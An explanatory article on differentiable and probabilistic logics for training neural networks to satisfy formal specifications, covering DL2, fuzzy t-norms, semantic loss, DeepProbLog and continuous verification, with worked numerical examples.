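# Quantitative and probabilistic logics for training neural networks to meet formal specifications

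## What problem are quantitative logics meant to solve?

A quantitative logic is a formal language whose formulas evaluate to numbers instead of only true or false. Machine learning researchers use such logics to train neural networks towards a specification, which is a logical formula that states what a network must do, such as "for every input in this region, output c is the largest". The number measures either how badly the network breaks the formula or how probable the formula is, and training can improve it step by step. These methods draw on fuzzy logic and probability theory. Interest in them comes mostly from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, because most networks lack the properties that people want to prove.

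### Networks, losses and specifications

A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of some sensors, into another. The weights $\theta$ are the adjustable numbers that determine what the function does. Training the network requires a data set of inputs paired with the desired outputs, and a loss, which is a function that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss lists its partial derivatives, one for each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It uses only the gradient at the current weights, so the weights stop changing where the gradient is zero.

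A network that sorts inputs into classes outputs a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. For example, if an input belongs to class c and the logits are a = 2.5, b = 1.0 and c = 2.0, the network wrongly predicts a. Cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss for classifiers, turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities here are a = 0.55, b = 0.12 and c = 0.33. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, about 1.10 in this case.

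The specification for this input requires c to be at least as large as both a and b, written $(a \le c) \wedge (b \le c)$, where $\wedge$ means "and". The violation of each comparison is the amount by which it fails, which is $a - c = 0.5$ for the first and $b - c = -1.0$ for the second. A negative violation means the network satisfies the comparison by a margin.

Specifications that people want to prove usually cover a whole region of inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes their common form as a precondition $P$ on the input and a postcondition $Q$ on the output of a network $f$, with the claim that $P(x)$ implies $Q(f(x))$ for every $x$. Its example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft controller that takes five measurements of a nearby intruder and outputs one of five advisories. One property requires that the network not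 advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. For image classifiers, the precondition is more often a small box around a known image, within which each pixel may shift by at most some $\varepsilon$. Requiring the prediction to stay correct throughout the box is a form of robustness.

Accurate networks rarely satisfy such formulas without being trained to. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of small classifiers trained on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs. The tests used Marabou, a verifier that tries to prove a specification for every input in a region or to find a counterexample. For the networks with ordinary training, Marabou proved robustness for between 0 and 1.5% of the test images, depending on the data set and the definition of robustness. In *Quantitative Linear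 Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026), the plain network reached 97.6% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, Marabou could not prove for any test image in the sample that the right class keeps the largest logit. No run hit the time limit, so Marabou must have found a counterexample for every image.

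Those percentages depend on how much the formula demands. A looser requirement is that a network should never rank a footwear class above the correct class for a piece of clothing, or a clothing class above the correct class for footwear. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the plain networks in the same study met this requirement on 19% of the sampled images. So data can teach some coarse structure, but Cordeiro and colleagues give a reason not to expect much more. The formula covers every input in the region, and almost none of those inputs are in the data set. Adding more samples does not obviously help. When Casadio and colleagues added perturbed copies of the training images to the data, the resulting networks resisted attack less well than the untouched baseline, which they call surprising. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) call the failure to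 learn the property the biggest obstacle to verification, ahead of the difficulty of the proofs.

### Why a verdict gives no gradient

The natural remedy is to train on the specification itself. The simplest penalty follows the formula's Boolean semantics, its ordinary true-or-false reading, and is 1 when the formula is false and 0 when it is true, but gradient descent cannot use it.

In the example the penalty is 1. A slight change to the weights might move the logits to c = 2.01 and a = 2.49, but the formula is still false and the penalty is still 1. Because the logits vary continuously with the weights, a formula that is violated or satisfied by a positive margin stays that way under every small enough change. The penalty is therefore flat around such weights, and its gradient is zero. The penalty changes only where c ties exactly for first place, and it jumps there, so it has no derivative.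 Except in degenerate networks, these ties occur on a boundary with zero volume in the space of weights. The same argument applies to a penalty that covers a whole box of inputs, because the worst violation over the box also varies continuously with the weights.

We can replace the verdict with the larger of the two violations, $\max(0.5, -1.0) = 0.5$. Its derivative is +1 with respect to a's logit, −1 with respect to c's and 0 with respect to b's, and the chain rule passes these derivatives on to the weights. If training could move the logits directly, one step of size 0.1 would give c = 2.1 and a = 2.4. The larger violation would drop to 0.3, which is measurable progress even though the formula is still false. Two more steps would give c = 2.3 and a = 2.2, a violation of −0.1, and the formula would be true. The logit of b would receive no signal in any of these steps, which is one reason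 why researchers have looked for alternatives to the maximum for combining the two violations.

A quantitative semantics assigns each formula a real number. A differentiable logic is a formal language together with a rule that turns each formula into a function that gradient descent can minimise. The value of this function for a given specification and network is the logical loss, and a lower loss means the network is closer to satisfying the specification.

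The way a specification is written also affects whether training can use it directly. Casadio and colleagues wrote the requirement on a classifier with the argmax operator ("the class with the highest score is c"), which has no useful derivative. They point out that DL2, an early differentiable logic, has to train for a substitute requirement, that the probability of the right class exceeds 0.52. This is stricter, since with three classes c can come first with a probability of 0.4. The 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues writes the original requirement as a series of comparisons between c and every other class, and training can reduce the violation of each comparison. This formula is equivalent to the argmax version except in how it treats ties, so the obstacle was partly one of notation.

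### The training objective

Lowering the logical loss alone would be a poor way to train a network, because many useless networks satisfy a given formula. Property-driven training therefore minimises the logical loss together with the prediction loss. In the form that Flinkow and colleagues use in 2026, with the symbols slightly simplified, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x, \hat y)} \Big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\hat y, f_\theta(\hat x)) + \lambda \max_{x \in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)} \mathcal{L}_\varphi(\hat y, f_\theta(x)) \Big].$$

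The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over data points $\hat x$ with their labels $\hat y$. The first term is the usual prediction loss at the data point. In the second, $\mathcal{L}_\varphi$ is the logical loss of the specification $\varphi$, and $B_\varepsilon(\hat x)$ is the box of all inputs in which no coordinate differs from $\hat x$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The maximum is the logical loss at the worst input in the box. The logits 2.0, 2.5 and 1.0 could easily belong to such an input, where $c$ has the highest logit on the original image but $a$ has the highest on a slightly altered copy.

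The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the specification counts relative to the data. In the 2026 experiments, $\lambda$ is proportional to the ratio between the sizes of the two terms' gradients, so that neither term dominates. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the two terms the weights $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$. It also allows boxes that do not surround any data point, which properties like those of ACAS Xu require.

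Nobody can check every input in the box during training, so an adversarial search replaces the maximum. It uses gradients to look for an input that violates the specification. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from an input inside the box and keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step, PGD computes the gradient of the logical loss with respect to the input and moves the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the box, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside. It returns the final input after a set number of steps.

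Training then updates the weights to lower the loss at that input, and the search starts again. It isn't obvious that this works, because the worst input changes as the weights change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2017) justifies the method for ordinary adversarial training using Danskin's theorem. For continuously differentiable functions, the theorem shows that the gradient at a true worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. This motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works, because PGD finds only an approximately worst input and many networks are not continuously differentiable. The paper also reports that the worst-case loss fell consistently in its training runs.

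The objective above uses the altered input only in the logical loss, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses it in the prediction loss. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) trains a network to locate the centre of a path in a camera image. It too uses the inputs that PGD finds only to push the network towards the specification, and leaves them out of the error on the path's position.

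### Continuous verification

A low logical loss after training means that the search found no serious violation, but one may still exist. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) states that training with a differentiable logic does not guarantee that the network satisfies its specification, and lists how to get such a guarantee as an open problem. Engineers therefore write the specification, train on it and check the network with a verifier. If the verifier fails to prove the formula, they retrain the network and run the verifier again.

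This loop is called continuous verification. Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz proposed the term in *Continuous verification of machine learning* with a broader meaning, for methods that exploit the continuous nature of learning algorithms. Later authors, including Casadio and colleagues, use it for the cycle of verifying and retraining. Researchers can use a counterexample from the verifier directly in the next round of retraining, but a run that times out produces no counterexample. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a case in which researchers wanted a monotone network (one whose output never falls as certain inputs rise) and retrained it on the counterexamples that the verifier produced.

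The loop makes sense only if training and verification use the same formula, but engineers commonly write the specification separately for each tool and judge informally that the versions agree. Cordeiro and colleagues note that researchers have found mismatches even for simple robustness. Vehicle, a tool built by Daggitt and colleagues, compiles a single specification into both a loss function and queries for the verifier. They test it on a simulated car that has to stay on a road in a crosswind, with a sensor that is off by up to 0.25 units. The proof that the car never leaves the road relies on one condition on the network that steers it. Whenever the last two position readings are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must stay below 1.25 in absolute value. A data set of good driving would not contain this condition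 explicitly. The engineers get it from the proof and then have to train the network to satisfy it.

### Degree of violation and probability

So far the number has measured the degree of violation, but differentiable logics use different scales. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) compares DL2, whose values run from 0 to infinity, with four fuzzy logics whose values stay between 0 and 1 and one logic that uses all the real numbers. Depending on the logic, "true" can mean exactly 0, exactly 1 or any positive number. If a logic gives larger values to truer formulas, changing the sign or subtracting the value from 1 gives a logical loss.

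The other reading treats the number as the probability that the formula is satisfied. The network's outputs represent its uncertainty about some facts, and a formula about those facts has a probability. In the running example, the softmax outputs give the statement "the label is b or c" a probability of 0.12 + 0.33 = 0.45. The statement "the label is c" has probability 0.33, and the negative logarithm of that is the same cross-entropy of 1.10 as before, so the ordinary prediction loss is already a simple case of this reading. The formula "c has the largest logit" is still false at this input, with a violation of 0.5, even though the label c has probability 0.33.

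A value between 0 and 1 can be a fuzzy truth value or a probability, and the two follow different rules. In a fuzzy logic, the value of "A and B" depends only on the values of A and B. To compute the probability of a compound formula, one must also know or assume how its parts depend on each other. For example, when a fair coin is tossed once, heads and tails each have probability 0.5, but "heads and tails" has probability 0 while "heads and heads" has probability 0.5, so the two 0.5s alone don't determine the answer.

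A second probability, easily confused with the first, is the chance that a randomly drawn input satisfies the specification. The uncertainty is only about which input is drawn, since the network's answer at each input is fixed. Suppose c has the largest logit on 99.9% of a box by volume. Then an input drawn uniformly from the box satisfies the formula with probability 0.999, even if the softmax gives c no more than 0.4 at any of those inputs. The Boolean claim that every input in the box satisfies the formula is still false.

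Casadio and colleagues measured this second probability by drawing random points from the box around each image and counting how many met the requirement. They got 100% for one definition of robustness and more than 98% for another, but dropped the measure as deceptively high, because random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions seldom land on the rare bad inputs. The figure is useful to someone who will only ever face random noise of that kind, but it is very weak evidence of safety against an attacker, who chooses the input.

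## How is a formula turned into a measure of violation?

Taking the larger of two violations works for a formula that joins two comparisons with "and". Specifications can also contain "or", "not" and "if ... then", nested to any depth, and designing a penalty by hand for each specification would be slow and error-prone. A differentiable logic instead translates formulas compositionally, using one rule to assign a number to each atomic comparison, such as $a \le c$, and one arithmetic operation per connective to combine those numbers. A program can then translate any formula by working outwards from the innermost comparisons.

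### DL2

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, introduced one of the first differentiable logics designed for machine learning. A value of 0 means true. For real-valued terms $x$ and $y$ and formulas $A$ and $B$, the main rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
L(x \le y) &= \max(x - y,\, 0) \\
L(x \ne y) &= \xi \text{ if } x = y, \text{ otherwise } 0 \\
L(A \wedge B) &= L(A) + L(B) \\
L(A \vee B) &= L(A) \cdot L(B)
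\end{aligned}$$

where $\xi$ is a positive constant. DL2 rewrites $x = y$ as "$x \le y$ and $y \le x$", which comes to $|x - y|$, and $x < y$ as "$x \le y$ and $x \ne y$". The terms can be logits, probabilities, distances or anything else that has a derivative almost everywhere.

In the running example, the logits are a = 2.5, b = 1.0 and c = 2.0, and the specification is $(a \le c) \wedge (b \le c)$. The DL2 loss is $\max(0.5, 0) + \max(-1.0, 0) = 0.5$. Its gradient is +1 for a and −1 for c. The comparison $b \le c$ contributes nothing because the network already satisfies it. Taking the maximum instead of the sum would give the same result here, but only because a single comparison fails. If c were 0.4, the comparisons would fail by 2.1 and 0.6, the loss would be 2.7, and all three logits would receive a gradient.

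One of Fischer and colleagues' experiments illustrates the product for "or". They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and grouped similar classes together. The specification required the total probability $p$ of each group, such as the five classes of people, to be either below $\varepsilon$ or above $1 - \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $p = 0.6$, the first comparison fails by 0.5 and the second by 0.3, so the loss is their product, 0.15. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so the comparison closer to being true contributes more to the gradient, and training raises $p$. At $p = 0.5$ the two contributions cancel, and the gradient is zero although the formula is false.

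This specification needs no labels, so Fischer and colleagues could apply it to the 60% of the images they treated as unlabelled. After training, the specification held for 90.9% of the test images, compared with 74.8% for a network trained on the labelled images alone, and accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%.

DL2 has no arithmetic operation for negation, because the loss of a formula doesn't determine the loss of its negation. Both $2 \le 3$ and $2 \le 100$ have a loss of 0, but their negations fail by 1 and by 98. Instead, DL2 pushes "not" inwards until it reaches the comparisons. "Not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B", "not (A or B)" becomes "not A and not B", and "not $x \le y$" becomes $y < x$. An implication "if A then B" becomes "not A or B".

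Written out in full, a robustness specification is such an implication: if $z$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the image, then the right class has a logit above some threshold $\delta$. A counterexample must lie inside the box and have a logit no higher than $\delta$, so searching for one means minimising

$$\max(\text{distance} - \varepsilon,\, 0) + \max(\text{logit} - \delta,\, 0).$$

Fischer and colleagues found this sum hard to minimise because its two terms have different magnitudes and the optimiser tends to reduce only one of them. They therefore remove the box from the formula and rely on PGD, which already keeps the input inside it. The same problem arises when DL2 searches for an image that meets a list of conditions. In one example, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 255 takes 6,144 comparisons, and removing them left only 11 terms in the loss.

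### What a loss of zero guarantees

Fischer and colleagues prove, by working through the structure of the formula, that the DL2 loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. A comparison has zero loss exactly when it is true. DL2 translates "and" as a sum of non-negative losses, which is zero exactly when every term is zero, and "or" as a product, which is zero exactly when some factor is zero. This result is a form of adequacy, a proved link between the value of the logical loss and satisfaction of the specification.

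The theorem applies to one input and one set of weights, so it doesn't cover the rest of the box. Under the theorem, a positive loss means only that the formula is false, whether the loss is 0.0001 or 1,000.

Training usually ends with a small positive average loss, which is hard to interpret. An average of 0.001 over 1,000 test inputs could mean that one input violates the specification by 1.0 and the other 999 satisfy it, or that every input violates it by 0.001. Fischer and colleagues aim to maximise the probability that the specification holds, and they minimise the average loss as an approximation. In this example, however, that probability could be 99.9% or 0% for the same average loss.

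The loss also depends on the scale of the logits. Halving every logit halves the loss of the running example without changing any prediction. Multiplying the losses of alternatives joined by "or" can shrink the result much further. If ten alternatives each have a loss of 0.1, the combined loss is $10^{-10}$, even though each alternative is as far from true as a single comparison with a loss of 0.1.

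An engineer can make a small loss more informative by adding a margin to each comparison. With $(a + 0.1 \le c) \wedge (b + 0.1 \le c)$, a DL2 loss below 0.1 at some input means that neither comparison fails by as much as 0.1, so c is the highest logit there. This reasoning still applies only to inputs where someone computes the loss. Fischer and colleagues used a margin of this kind in a constraint requiring pictures of cars to score higher for "truck" than for "dog".

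If the logit of c in the running example rises to 3.0, both comparisons hold, so the DL2 loss and its gradient with respect to every logit are zero. The loss is zero whether c leads by 0.01 or by 10, so minimising it doesn't increase a small lead, which may disappear at a neighbouring input.

Flinkow and colleagues point out that the flat region also hampers adversarial search. At an input that satisfies the formula, the gradient gives no direction towards a higher loss. Fischer and colleagues instead minimise the loss of the negated formula. With c = 3.0, the negation "$c < a$ or $c < b$" has a loss of $0.5 \times 2.0 = 1.0$. Its gradient is −2.0 for a, −0.5 for b and +2.5 for c, so the search tries to raise a, the closest rival, and to lower c. This gives the search a direction, but the weights still receive no gradient from the logical loss unless the search finds a violation.

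In Fischer and colleagues' own tests, DL2 increased how often networks met their specifications. On MNIST, the share of test cases that met a robustness constraint rose from 0 to 99.96%, while accuracy stayed at 99.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, training with a limit on how fast the network's outputs change raised the share from 0 to 98.6% but cut accuracy from 92.8% to 81.1%. A constraint on how the outputs should change along the line between two MNIST images was harder to learn, and the share that met it rose only from 17.6% to 42.2%. All these shares were measured in tests, not proved.

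### Fuzzy logics

Fuzzy logics, which are much older than DL2, use truth values from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the logical loss is 1 minus the truth value. The operation for "and" is a t-norm, which is any operation whose result doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, and equals $x$ when the inputs are $x$ and 1. Differentiable logics mostly use four t-norms, each with a matching "or" and "if ... then". The last column of the table applies when $x > y$. When $x \le y$, every implication has truth value 1.

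| Logic | $x$ and $y$ | $x$ or $y$ | if $x$ then $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(x, y)$ | $\max(x, y)$ | $y$ |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(x + y - 1,\, 0)$ | $\min(x + y,\, 1)$ | $1 - x + y$ |
| Product | $xy$ | $x + y - xy$ | $y / x$ |
| Yager | $\max\big(1 - ((1-x)^r + (1-y)^r)^{1/r},\, 0\big)$ | $\min\big((x^r + y^r)^{1/r},\, 1\big)$ | $1 - ((1-y)^r - (1-x)^r)^{1/r}$ |

Yager's logic has a parameter $r \ge 1$. It coincides with Łukasiewicz's at $r = 1$ and approaches Gödel's as $r$ grows.

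Papers that use the same logic can still have different losses, because they define the other connectives differently. The implications in the table come from Flinkow and colleagues. Ślusarz and colleagues instead combine Gödel's minimum with the implication $\max(1 - x, y)$. When $x$ and $y$ are both 0.5, this implication gives 0.5, while the Gödel implication in the table gives 1. Negation is usually $1 - x$, but Flinkow and colleagues list a version for Gödel and product logic that is 1 when $x = 0$ and 0 for every other $x$, which has no useful gradient. The implications they use for these two logics are also flat whenever $x \le y$.

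None of these operations applies directly to logits, which can be any real numbers. Some of the early work simply assumed that every atomic formula came with a truth value. To train on a comparison such as $a \le c$, one must first squash it into the range from 0 to 1. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, use a ratio. For positive $x$ and $y$, the truth value of $x \le y$ is

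$$1 - \max\left(\frac{x - y}{x + y},\, 0\right).$$

In the running example, $a \le c$ gets $1 - 0.5/4.5 = 0.889$ and $b \le c$ gets 1. Gödel's "and" gives $\min(0.889, 1) = 0.889$, and Łukasiewicz's gives $0.889 + 1 - 1 = 0.889$. Every t-norm must agree here, because combining a value with 1 leaves it unchanged. The logical loss is 0.111 in both logics. The logics differ only when more than one comparison fails, as the results for other logits of c show (with a = 2.5 and b = 1.0 throughout):

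| Logit of c | DL2 loss | Gödel loss | Łukasiewicz loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.724 | 1 |

With c = 0.4, the two comparisons have truth values of 0.276 and 0.571. Gödel's minimum uses only the first, so $b \le c$ gets no gradient although it is false. This violates shadow-lifting, the property that improving any one part of a formula improves the whole. Łukasiewicz's "and" gives 0 because the two values add up to less than 1. The result stays at 0 under small changes, so the worst output in the table gets no gradient at all. Longer formulas reach this flat region at higher truth values. A ten-class problem has nine rival classes, and the result is 0 even if each of the nine comparisons has a truth value of 0.88.

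The squashing rule matters as much as the choice of connectives. Ślusarz and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent of the difference, which rises from 0 towards 1. This gives $a \le c$ a truth value of $1 - \tanh(0.5) = 0.538$, compared with 0.889 under the ratio-based rule. Adding 100 to every logit changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the prediction, but it raises the ratio-based truth value from 0.889 to 0.998. The hyperbolic tangent rule avoids this because it depends only on the difference. However, its gradient shrinks as the violation grows, so larger violations get weaker corrections. If a comparison fails by 5, the gradient is about 0.0002.

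Squashing also weakens the link to Boolean truth. Ślusarz and colleagues give the example of $5 \le 3$, which gets a truth value of 0.75 under the ratio rule, while its negation, which is true, gets only 0.25. In Gödel and product logic, a formula with a truth value of exactly 1 is still certain to be true, but Łukasiewicz's logic lacks this guarantee. The formula "$5 \le 3$ or $5 \le 3$" scores $\min(0.75 + 0.75, 1) = 1$, so a false formula has zero loss. The same thing happens in Yager's logic with $r = 2$. Affeldt and colleagues first tried to prove Yager's logic sound by analogy with the others, and found the mistake when they formalised the proofs in Coq, a program that checks each proof step. The problem doesn't affect the running specification, because a Łukasiewicz "and" equals 1 only if both of its parts do.

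### Logic Tensor Networks and probabilistic soft logic

Squashing is unnecessary if the atomic formulas have truth values from the start. In Logic Tensor Networks, which Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, each object is a vector and each predicate, such as "is a cat", is a neural network with an output between 0 and 1. Fuzzy connectives combine these outputs, and training adjusts the networks to make a collection of formulas as true as possible. Ślusarz and colleagues note that the variables range over finite lists of objects. "Every cat is an animal" therefore covers only the cats in the list, whereas a robustness specification has to cover every point in a box.

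Probabilistic soft logic applies Łukasiewicz's connectives to weighted rules, such as "if two people are friends and one votes for a party, so does the other". If the condition has a truth value of 0.9 and the conclusion 0.6, the implication has a truth value of 0.7 and the penalty is 0.3. The system adds up the weighted penalties of all its rules and looks for the truth values that minimize the total.

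Fischer and colleagues criticise this approach with an example in which two truth values $x_0$ and $x_1$ should both be 1 and both start at 0.2. The Łukasiewicz value of the conjunction, $\max(x_0 + x_1 - 1, 0)$, is 0 and its gradient is also 0, so gradient descent can't start. The DL2 loss is $|x_0 - 1| + |x_1 - 1|$, and minimising it raises both values. The criticism is right about the conjunction, but a user of probabilistic soft logic could enter the two requirements as separate rules. The penalties would then be $1 - x_0$ and $1 - x_1$, and their sum has the same gradient as the DL2 loss.

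Probabilistic soft logic defines a probability density over complete assignments of truth values, and the density is higher when the total penalty is lower. The truth values themselves are not probabilities. If one assignment gives "Ann votes for the party" a truth value of 0.6, that does not mean there is a 60% chance that she does.

The connectives also ignore how events depend on each other, as the coin example showed. If A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. Łukasiewicz's "and" gives the lowest of these values and Gödel's gives the highest. Product logic gives 0.42, which is right only if the events are independent. The running example has no uncertain event for a probability to describe. The logits are known and $2.5 \le 2.0$ is false, so 0.889 only measures how narrowly the inequality fails on one particular scale.

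### Equivalent formulas with different losses

Two formulas are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same cases. A verifier can prove one only if the other is also true, but their losses and gradients in training can be very different. In the running example, let A be the comparison $a \le c$, which fails by 0.5. DL2 gives "A" a loss of 0.5 and "A and A" a loss of 1.0 with twice the gradient, so repeating a requirement gives it more weight. "A or A" has a loss of 0.25, and its gradient fades as the violation approaches zero. In product logic, the truth value falls from 0.889 for "A" to 0.790 for "A and A". Repetition does not change the value under Gödel's minimum and maximum.

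A long specification can easily contain redundant requirements. For example, one engineer might require an output to be at most 10, and another might require it to be at most 12. The first limit already implies the second, but at an output of 15, DL2 adds the two violations to get 8 instead of 5, so this output counts for more than the engineers intended. Units also affect how much a violation counts. A height that is 30 metres too great adds 30 to the loss, while an angle that is 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) too large adds only 0.3.

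Rewriting a formula in an equivalent form can also change its loss. For example, "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)", but if A fails by 0.5 while B and C hold, DL2 gives the first a loss of 0.5 and the second a loss of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A trivially true part can also affect the loss. Flinkow and colleagues write classification robustness as a comparison between the right class and every class, including itself. They had to change this formula for a loss based on signal temporal logic, a language for requirements over time, because comparing the right class with itself gives exactly 0, and that loss's "and" does not work properly when one part is 0.

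Fischer and colleagues make use of this dependence by rewriting the requirement that the largest entry of a list stay below some bound, which gives a gradient only for that entry. Their version is a conjunction that requires every entry to stay below the bound, so it can give a gradient for every entry that is too large. They report much faster optimisation with this version.

Someone writing a specification for training therefore has to choose among equivalent forms. Removing redundant requirements and putting all comparisons on similar scales helps. If a tool compiles the training loss and the verifier's query from the same text, a rewrite made for readability can change the trained network even though the property to be proved stays the same. Affeldt and colleagues suggest that DL2, which is sensitive to repetition, may be an ideal translation for a language that deliberately distinguishes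 "A" from "A and A".

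## How is a formula turned into a probability?

Equivalent formulas such as "A" and "A and A" always have the same probability, so a loss built on probability does not change when a formula is replaced by an equivalent one, whereas the losses of DL2 and most fuzzy logics can. The atomic formulas are uncertain statements, such as "this image shows a 3" or "this edge is on the shortest path", rather than comparisons between known logits. The network's outputs give the probabilities of these statements, and the specification defines which combinations of them are allowed for a single input.

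### Weighted model counting

A world assigns true or false to every fact. A formula is either true or false in each world, so its probability is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Adding up those probabilities is called weighted model counting.

Suppose a network gives fact A a probability of 0.6 and fact B a probability of 0.3, and the specification is "exactly one of A, B". If the facts are independent, the probability of each world is a product:

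| World | Probability | Exactly one? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | no |
| A only | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | yes |
| B only | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | yes |
| neither | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | no |

The formula has a probability of 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. For $n$ independent facts with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the general rule is

$$P(\varphi) = \sum_{w \text{ satisfies } \varphi} \;\; \prod_{i \text{ true in } w} p_i \prod_{i \text{ false in } w} (1 - p_i).$$

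*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) trains networks on the negative logarithm of this probability, called the semantic loss. In the example it is $-\ln 0.54$, or about 0.62. The probability of "exactly one" is $p_A + p_B - 2 p_A p_B$, whose derivative is $1 - 2 p_B = 0.4$ with respect to $p_A$ and $1 - 2 p_A = -0.2$ with respect to $p_B$. Training therefore raises $p_A$ and lowers $p_B$, favouring the allowed world that is already more probable.

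Xu and colleagues derive this loss from a list of axioms and prove that only this loss and its multiples satisfy them all. One axiom requires that a stricter formula never has a lower loss than a weaker one. Equivalent formulas therefore have equal losses, because each is at least as strict as the other. Another axiom requires the loss of a single fact to match the cross-entropy for the corresponding label. The loss of a complete world is the sum of the losses of its facts, which relies on the assumption of independence.

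A small semantic loss is easier to interpret than a small DL2 loss. A semantic loss of 0.05 means that worlds drawn at random from the network's outputs satisfy the formula 95% of the time. Most systems instead round each output to true or false, and the rounded world can break a formula that is probably true. If ten outputs are all 0.9, the formula "at least one of the ten is false" has a probability of $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, but rounding makes all ten true. With $n$ facts, the rounded world has a probability of at least $2^{-n}$, so it must satisfy any formula whose probability exceeds $1 - 2^{-n}$. For ten facts, that threshold is about 0.999.

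Xu and colleagues first tested the loss on classifiers trained with few labels. The formula required each image to belong to exactly one class, so even unlabelled images provided a training signal. With 100 labelled MNIST images, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. The logic may account for little of this gain, since a standard penalty on uncertain predictions, which uses no formula, reached 96.3%.

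Their other tests used constraints for which no such simple substitute exists. In one, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some edges removed, and the formula required the chosen edges to form a valid path. Valid paths rose from 7.0% to 69.9% of predictions, and exact matches with the correct path rose from 5.6% to 28.5%, while accuracy on individual edges fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. In another test, a network had to rank four types of sushi by a person's tastes, and valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3% of predictions. Despite these large gains, about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the formula.

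### Exact probability and product logic

Product fuzzy logic also multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, and it gives the exact probability if the facts are independent and each appears only once in the formula. When a fact appears twice, its value can differ from the probability, because the fuzzy connectives treat the two occurrences as independent facts. For example, if A has a probability of 0.5, product logic gives "A or not A" a value of $0.5 + 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.75$, but the formula's probability is 1 because it is true in every world.

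Product logic also gives different values to two equivalent formulas for "exactly one of A, B" when A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.3. The formula "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" gets $0.42 + 0.12 - 0.42 \times 0.12 = 0.49$, while "(A or B) and not (A and B)" gets $0.72 \times 0.82 = 0.59$. Weighted model counting gives 0.54 for both.

The discrepancy also affects training. The product value of "A or not A" is $1 - p + p^2$, whose derivative is $2p - 1$. At $p = 0.8$, training to increase this value would push $p$ towards 1, although the formula is true whether or not A is. The exact probability is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

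Xu and colleagues had even more trouble with Łukasiewicz's connectives when they tried probabilistic soft logic as a baseline for the "exactly one class" formula. One way of writing the formula had a truth value of 1 for every output. Another had truth values that stayed within 0.01 of 1, which varied too little for the network to learn anything useful.

### Probabilistic logic programs

Some specifications are easier to write as a program than as a single formula. ProbLog is a logic programming language in which each basic fact has a probability and the rules for drawing conclusions from those facts are certain. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a burglar alarm. The probability of a burglary is 0.1, of an earthquake 0.2, and of Mary hearing the alarm 0.5. Under the rules, either event sets off the alarm, and Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she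 hears it.

The distribution semantics treats the basic facts of such a program as independent, so every combination of them is a world with a probability. The rules determine what else is true in that world. The probability of a query such as "Mary calls" is the total probability of the worlds in which the rules make it true. At least one of the two events happens with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$, so Mary calls with probability $0.5 \times 0.28 = 0.14$.

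DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of the probabilities. In its best-known example, the input is a pair of handwritten digits and the only label is their sum. A network turns each image into ten probabilities, one per digit, and a single rule states that the answer is the sum of the two digits. If $p_k$ is the probability that the first image shows $k$, and $q_k$ the same for the second, then

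$$P(\text{sum} = 8) = p_0 q_8 + p_1 q_7 + \dots + p_8 q_0.$$

The derivative of this sum with respect to $p_3$ is $q_5$. If the network is 90% sure that the second image shows a 5, the gradient for "the first image shows a 3" is therefore 0.9, and the gradients for the other digits add up to at most 0.1. In effect, the rule turns the label for the pair into a label for one image. Early in training, when the network can't yet recognise digits, pairs labelled 0 or 18 help because only one combination of digits produces each total.

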